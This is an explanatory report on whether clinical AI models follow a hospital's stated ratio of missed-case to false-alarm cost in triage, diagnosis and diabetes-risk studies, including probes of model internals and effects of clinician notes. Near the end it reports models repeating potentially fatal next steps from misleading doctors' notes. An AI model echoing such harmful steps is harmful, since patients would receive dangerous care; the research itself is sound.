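An external threshold requires a probability for every patient and software to apply the threshold. A hospital can instead state in the model's instructions how much worse it considers a missed case than a false alarm. For a ratio of 10:1, it might instruct the model to treat keeping an emergency patient at home as ten times as serious as sending in someone who could have stayed there. The model then has to estimate the patient's risk, determine how much risk justifies a hospital visit under that ratio, and advise accordingly.

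### Triage with seven stated ratios

In July 2026, Yamin and colleagues tested such instructions on all 1,248 of their triage cases, using six models at three reasoning settings each. They used seven ratios, weighting the two errors equally (1:1) or counting either one 5, 10 or 100 times as much as the other. The corresponding action thresholds range from 99% to 1%. The researchers then inferred a ratio from each model's decisions, as they had for the defaults, and compared it with the stated ratio.

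| Models | Reasoning | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Any setting | Followed it closely, even with minimal reasoning |
| GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash | On | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash | Off or minimal | Barely moved |
| Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 | Any setting | Moved the right way but too little, especially at the extremes |

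With reasoning turned off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models kept sending people in for care even when their risk was fairly low, whatever the prompt said, so a hospital could not have used the prompt to reduce needless visits. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money may therefore also stop the model from following the hospital's policy.

The team also tried stating the threshold itself, such as 9% for a 10:1 ratio, and got similar results. Models without reasoning still barely changed their decisions, so converting a ratio into a threshold cannot be their only difficulty. They may be unable to compare a patient's risk with any stated threshold when they have to answer immediately.

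Stating a ratio of 5:1 or 10:1 raised the share of emergencies caught by GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, by roughly 50% without adding false alarms. The paper does not give the starting share. If it was 48%, as for ChatGPT Health, a relative increase of 50% would bring it to 72%, and the model would miss about 18 of the 64 emergencies instead of 33. If the increase was 50 percentage points, the model would miss almost none. On the larger set of cases, which used a wider definition of an emergency, the increase was roughly 30%, with slightly more false alarms.

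A hospital could compensate for a weak response, such as that of the Claude models, by overstating its ratio. Suppose a model acts at 5:1 when told 10:1, and at 10:1 when told 30:1. A hospital that wants 10:1 would write 30:1. It could find the right number by testing several on reviewed local cases and keeping the one with the lowest weighted total of errors, as it would for an external threshold. Even a model that follows ratios exactly needs this check if its probabilities are poorly calibrated, because it will apply the ratio to inaccurate risk estimates. However, staff who read the overstated ratio would misunderstand the hospital's policy, and the number might need changing after every software update.

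Yamin and colleagues recommend stating priorities in ordinary language and describe their own prompts that way, but the template they print is more formal. In it, they assign a cost of 10 to a missed emergency and 1 to an unnecessary visit, tell the model that it has training in decision analysis, and ask for the choice with the lowest expected cost. A hospital's everyday wording might not work as well.

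They also recommend testing models at several ratios, because testing only the default can mislead. A model that follows instructions well may look unsafe because its default is wrong for the hospital. Testing only the default may also fail to reveal that a model ignores instructions, if its default happens to suit the hospital.

### Diagnosis, where steering was less reliable

In their study of diagnosis, published in May 2026, Yamin and colleagues stated three costs in the prompt, one for each type of error and one for deferring. They scored how far the inferred ratios moved from the model's default towards the stated ones, with 0 meaning no change and 1 meaning that the model reached the target. They measured this distance in doublings. If the default is 2:1 and the stated ratio is 8:1, the target is two doublings away, so a move to 4:1 scores 0.5, a move to 16:1 scores 1.5, and a move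 to 1:1 scores −0.5. The researchers counted scores between 0.8 and 1.2 as on target, which here means a ratio between about 6:1 and 11:1.

The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but by very uneven amounts. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort hit the target most often, GPT-5 with minimal effort fell short most often, and Llama 4 Scout overshot most often. GPT-5's ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high effort and 25% with minimal effort, and DeepSeek-R1's did so even more often. These reversals were more common for the ratio of misses to false alarms than for the penalty for deferring. They are worse than no response because an instruction meant to reduce missed cases would increase them.

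Some of these failures may matter less than their scores suggest. If a model's default ratio is 9:1 and the target is 10:1, a fall to 8:1 scores about −1.1 and a rise to 12:1 scores about 2.7, although neither shift would change the advice for many patients. If a model defers on nearly every patient, its default ratio is hard to estimate from its decisions, so it is also uncertain which way the ratio moved, if it moved at all.

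The uneven response largely explains why the inferred weights predicted the gains from instruction only moderately well (a correlation of 0.56). Those predictions account for about 31% of the variation in the gains, compared with about 83% for predictions based on the weights the models actually adopted (a correlation of 0.91).

### Supplying a probability changes the weighting too

A hospital might want to leave the model's weighting of errors unchanged and correct only its risk estimates, for example by pasting the output of a validated risk score into the prompt. Yamin and colleagues tested this with prompts that gave a probability but didn't specify how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Some prompts gave the patient's reference probability, calculated from the data or network underlying the case. Others repeated the model's own earlier estimate.

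The table gives the consistency score under each prompt. Each score uses the weights inferred for that prompt, so a high score doesn't mean that the model applied the costs it was given.

| Model | No addition | Costs stated | Reference probability supplied | Own estimate supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 82.2% | 77.4% | 89.8% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 74.6% | 77.3% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
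| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 76.7% | 90.6% | 85.0% |

Including a written probability in the prompt made all four models more consistent, but it also changed the tradeoff implied by their decisions. They deferred less often, as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis. This happened even when the number was the model's own estimate, which added no information about the patient. The prompt's wording may be partly responsible. It presented the number as someone's estimate without identifying whose, so the models may have treated it as a conclusive outside finding.

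As a result, better probabilities did not bring the expected benefit. If supplying the reference probability had changed only the model's probability estimate, applying the model's old decision rule to the reference probability would have predicted the gain. Those predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual gains, so actual gains tended to be smaller where larger ones were predicted. Allowing for the change in weights raised the correlation to 0.75. A hospital that adds a risk score to a chatbot's prompt could therefore unintentionally make the chatbot pass fewer cases to clinicians. Stating the harm of each type of error alongside the probability might prevent this, but the study did not test the two together.

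### Whether the ratio reaches the decision

A model that doesn't follow a stated ratio may not represent it internally, or may represent it without using it. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues tested these explanations by examining the internals of four open-weight models, Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 32 billion). All four date from 2024 and answer without extended reasoning, so the results are better evidence of how steering can fail than of how often it fails in current models.

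The cases were 768 women from a public diabetes data set. Each prompt listed eight facts, such as age, blood glucose and body mass index, and asked whether the woman's risk of developing diabetes was HIGH or LOW. When the prompt did not say how serious a missed case or a false alarm would be, all four models answered HIGH for most women: 88% to 98% of those with diabetes and 51% to 72% of the others.

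Other prompts gave one of 11 ratios: 1:1, five from 2:1 to 20:1, and five from 1:2 to 1:20. The researchers worded each ratio in three ways. The original wording compared the "cost of a false negative" with that of a false positive and explained both terms. The second gave the cost of missing a patient as a multiple of the cost of flagging one unnecessarily. The third compared the seriousness of a missed diagnosis with that of an unnecessary alert.

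#### Reading the models' internal states

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers that the next layer builds on. A linear probe tests whether a particular fact can be read from such a list. Liu and colleagues used one to test for which error the prompt gave more weight. They averaged the lists from prompts that put more weight on misses, did the same for prompts that put more weight on false alarms, and took the direction from one average to the other. They then checked whether the lists for patients left out of this step fell on the correct side of the midpoint between the two averages.

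A probe of the same kind for diabetes reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, about as good as conventional classifiers on these data. The probe for which error was weighted more heavily was perfect in the early layers, but this alone means little because the two sets of prompts contain different words and early layers mostly reflect the text. Both diabetes risk and which error was weighted more heavily were still readable at the depth where the answer was forming, so the models had encoded both. In the larger Llama model, this was around layer 31, where the error-weighting probe began to weaken just as the model's answer became readable.

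In the two larger models, the more the model's internal state for a patient shifted between the 1:20 and 20:1 ratios, the more its answer for that patient tended to change. The correlations reached 0.66 for Llama and 0.73 for Qwen. In the smaller models, the correlations were moderately negative.

#### The mirror and coherence tests

A model that uses the ratio properly should become more likely to answer HIGH when the weight on misses rises from 2:1 to 20:1, and less likely when the weight on false alarms rises from 1:2 to 1:20. Liu and colleagues call this the mirror test. A model that reacts only to the size of the number would move in the same direction both times.

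Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed, both of them larger models with the original wording. In the larger Llama model, the odds of answering HIGH roughly doubled when the weight on misses rose tenfold, and fell by about a fifth when the weight on false alarms rose tenfold. In the larger Qwen model, the odds rose by about 60% in the first case and fell by about half in the second.

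Both models failed with the other two wordings, although the meaning was the same. With the third wording, the larger Qwen model moved the wrong way, towards LOW, when misses carried more weight. The count depends somewhat on the ratios compared. When the researchers replaced 20:1 with 10:1 and 1:20 with 1:10, the larger Llama model's two responses also moved in opposite directions with the other wordings.

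The coherence test checks, for each woman separately, whether the tendency to answer HIGH rises and falls in the right order over all five ratios on each side. It is done per patient because an average can hide erratic answers. The same two combinations did best, with broadly correct ordering on both sides for 78% of women in the Llama model and 85% in the Qwen model. In nine of the other ten combinations, the share of women with such ordering was at most 38%.

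In the larger Llama model, 68% to 94% of the internal response to a larger number was the same whether the number applied to misses or to false alarms. The model's internal states seem to have reflected the number's size more strongly than which error it applied to, which may explain its answers. This is not proof of the cause, because the researchers did not alter the internal states to see whether the answers changed. Their tests also check only the direction and order of the responses, so a model could pass both and still adjust its responses far too little.

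A hospital can run the mirror test on its own wording without access to the model's internals. It gives the model the same cases with ratios of 20:1, 2:1, 1:2 and 1:20 and counts the referrals each time. The number of referrals should fall at each step. The test does not need the patients' true outcomes, so it is easy to repeat after an update.

### Why the three studies differ

| | Triage | Diagnosis | Diabetes risk |
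|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Yamin and colleagues | Yamin and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
| Models | GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude 5, DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout | Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 |
| Possible answers | Emergency department now, or not | Ill, not ill, or defer | HIGH or LOW risk |
| Instruction | Costs, with a request to minimise expected cost | Costs, with a request to consider them | One sentence giving the ratio |

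The clearest evidence that reasoning helps comes from the triage study, where the same DeepSeek models, given the same cases and wording, followed the ratio with reasoning on and barely responded to it with reasoning off. General ability also seems to matter, since GPT-5.4 needed only minimal reasoning and only the larger models passed the mirror test. But reasoning is not enough by itself, since DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, moved the wrong way more often than any other model in the diagnosis study.

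The diagnosis task was also harder. The models had to balance three penalties instead of two, and because they often deferred, there were fewer decisions from which to infer how they weighed missed cases against false alarms. Some of their apparent failure to follow instructions may therefore be measurement error.

The difference in instructions could matter as much as the difference in models. Only the triage prompt included instructions for using the costs. The diabetes prompt asked whether a patient's risk was high, and a model could sensibly answer that from the risk alone, since the cost of an error does not change how likely a woman is to develop diabetes. Asking whether to refer her for a test would have made the ratio more obviously relevant. But the choice of question cannot explain the failures under reworded instructions, because the question stayed the same. None of the three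 studies tried several everyday wordings of a ratio on the newer models, so a hospital can't assume that GPT-5.4 would follow the hospital's own phrasing as closely as it followed the template.

### Training a model to follow a ratio

Training could make the model's response depend less on wording. Yamin and colleagues mention fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as one way to align a system with a chosen ratio, but they did not test it. For example, the developer could score the model's advice on practice cases, subtracting ten points for each missed emergency and one for each needless visit. The model would then score best by sending in everyone whose risk of an emergency is above about 9%.

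Like cost-sensitive training of a classifier, this would hold the model to one ratio, here 10:1. A developer could instead vary the ratio between practice cases, state it in each one, and score the model's advice by it. To prevent the failures that Liu and colleagues found, the practice cases would have to include large numbers attached to each kind of error, in many wordings.

The mix of training cases also matters. Suppose half of them are emergencies, compared with 10% of real callers, and the model learns to judge risk from that mix. Symptoms that it associates with a 9% risk would then carry a real risk of only about 1.1%. A model trained to treat a missed emergency as 10 times as bad as a false alarm would, in use, act as if it were about 90 times as bad. Scoring can also have side effects. In one case, training on medical checklists led a small model to bury its referrals in long answers.

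Developers can also change a model's internal activity while it runs. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) added patterns called "steering vectors" to that activity and found that these reliably shifted outputs in the intended direction. They studied attitudes to risk in general, not clinical errors. The overlap that Liu and colleagues found could make cost ratios harder to steer, because a pattern that mostly represents a large number might push the answer the same way whichever error the number belongs to. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

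### Asking the user

A hospital can state its ratio in an instruction written in advance, but the system has to learn a patient's own ratio from the conversation. Few people could state one, though many could say how likely an emergency would have to be before they went in. Suppose a caller would go in tonight if 1 in 20 people with the same symptoms had an emergency, but not if 1 in 50 did. The caller's threshold is between 2% and 5%, so the ratio is between 19:1 and 49:1. If the estimated risk is 8%, it is above that whole range, and the system can advise going in without a more exact figure.

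Yamin and colleagues recommend that systems ask for priorities before they advise, but they did not test such a system in either of their studies. Basu's experiment suggests that the answers would have some effect, since statements about risk tolerance changed models' recommendations more than other stated values did.

A preference should change the threshold but not the risk estimate, and models do not always keep the two separate. In the diagnosis study by Yamin and colleagues, mentioning costs shifted Llama 4 Scout's risk estimates about twice as much as repeating the question, but had little effect on GPT-5's estimates at high reasoning effort. A system could avoid the problem by estimating the risk in a separate conversation that doesn't mention preferences.

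Callers may also mix preferences with information about their symptoms. A caller who says they don't want to waste a doctor's time may have a high threshold for seeking care, or may be playing down severe pain. A chatbot that treats every such remark as a preference would miss emergencies among patients who are reluctant to complain. The chatbot would be safer if it first asked how bad the pain is, and then what the caller would want to do at a given level of risk.

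### Opinions that act as instructions

Models also respond to opinions that nobody meant as instructions. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how a doctor's view changes a model's answers, using 21 variants of eight models and 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model listed possible diagnoses and next steps, in some runs from the case alone and in others with a doctor's notes added. Some notes came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis, while others were misleading and left it out.

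The expert notes strongly affected the models' answers, even though the prompt told the models to do their own analysis. The share of runs in which a model and the expert had at least three next steps in common rose from 20% to 54%. The notes also increased how often the correct diagnosis appeared on the model's list by an average of 20.4 percentage points, while misleading notes reduced it by an average of 5.4 points. That drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and zero for Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning. For GPT-5, it shrank from 10.4 points without reasoning to between 1.7 and 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings.

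On these averages, showing a model the doctor's notes helps it list the correct diagnosis if the notes contain that diagnosis in more than about 21% of cases (5.4/25.8). This overstates the benefit, because the model adds nothing by repeating a correct diagnosis the doctor has already made. A second opinion is most valuable when the doctor has missed the disease, and in those cases the notes make the model more likely to miss it too. Asking for the model's answer before showing it the notes would avoid this.

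The misleading notes also proposed harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of those that clinicians judged potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11%. Lopez and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to run each case 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, which cut the average repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. But this rule would also discard a correct warning that appeared in a minority of runs, so it could add missed cases. The second was to tell the model that the clinician was uncertain. In the three models tested, this recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert ones.

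The study did not estimate cost ratios, so it is unclear whether the notes changed the models' probability estimates, their weighting of errors, or both. A change in the estimate can be reasonable, because a doctor's opinion is evidence. Asking the model for a probability with and without the doctor's remark would help to distinguish the two effects. Suppose a doctor describes a caller as anxious, and the model's estimated probability of an emergency falls from 12% to 6%. Under a hospital's 10:1 policy, the advice should then change from going to hospital to staying at home. If the estimate stays at 12% and the advice still changes, the remark has made the model depart from the hospital's ratio.
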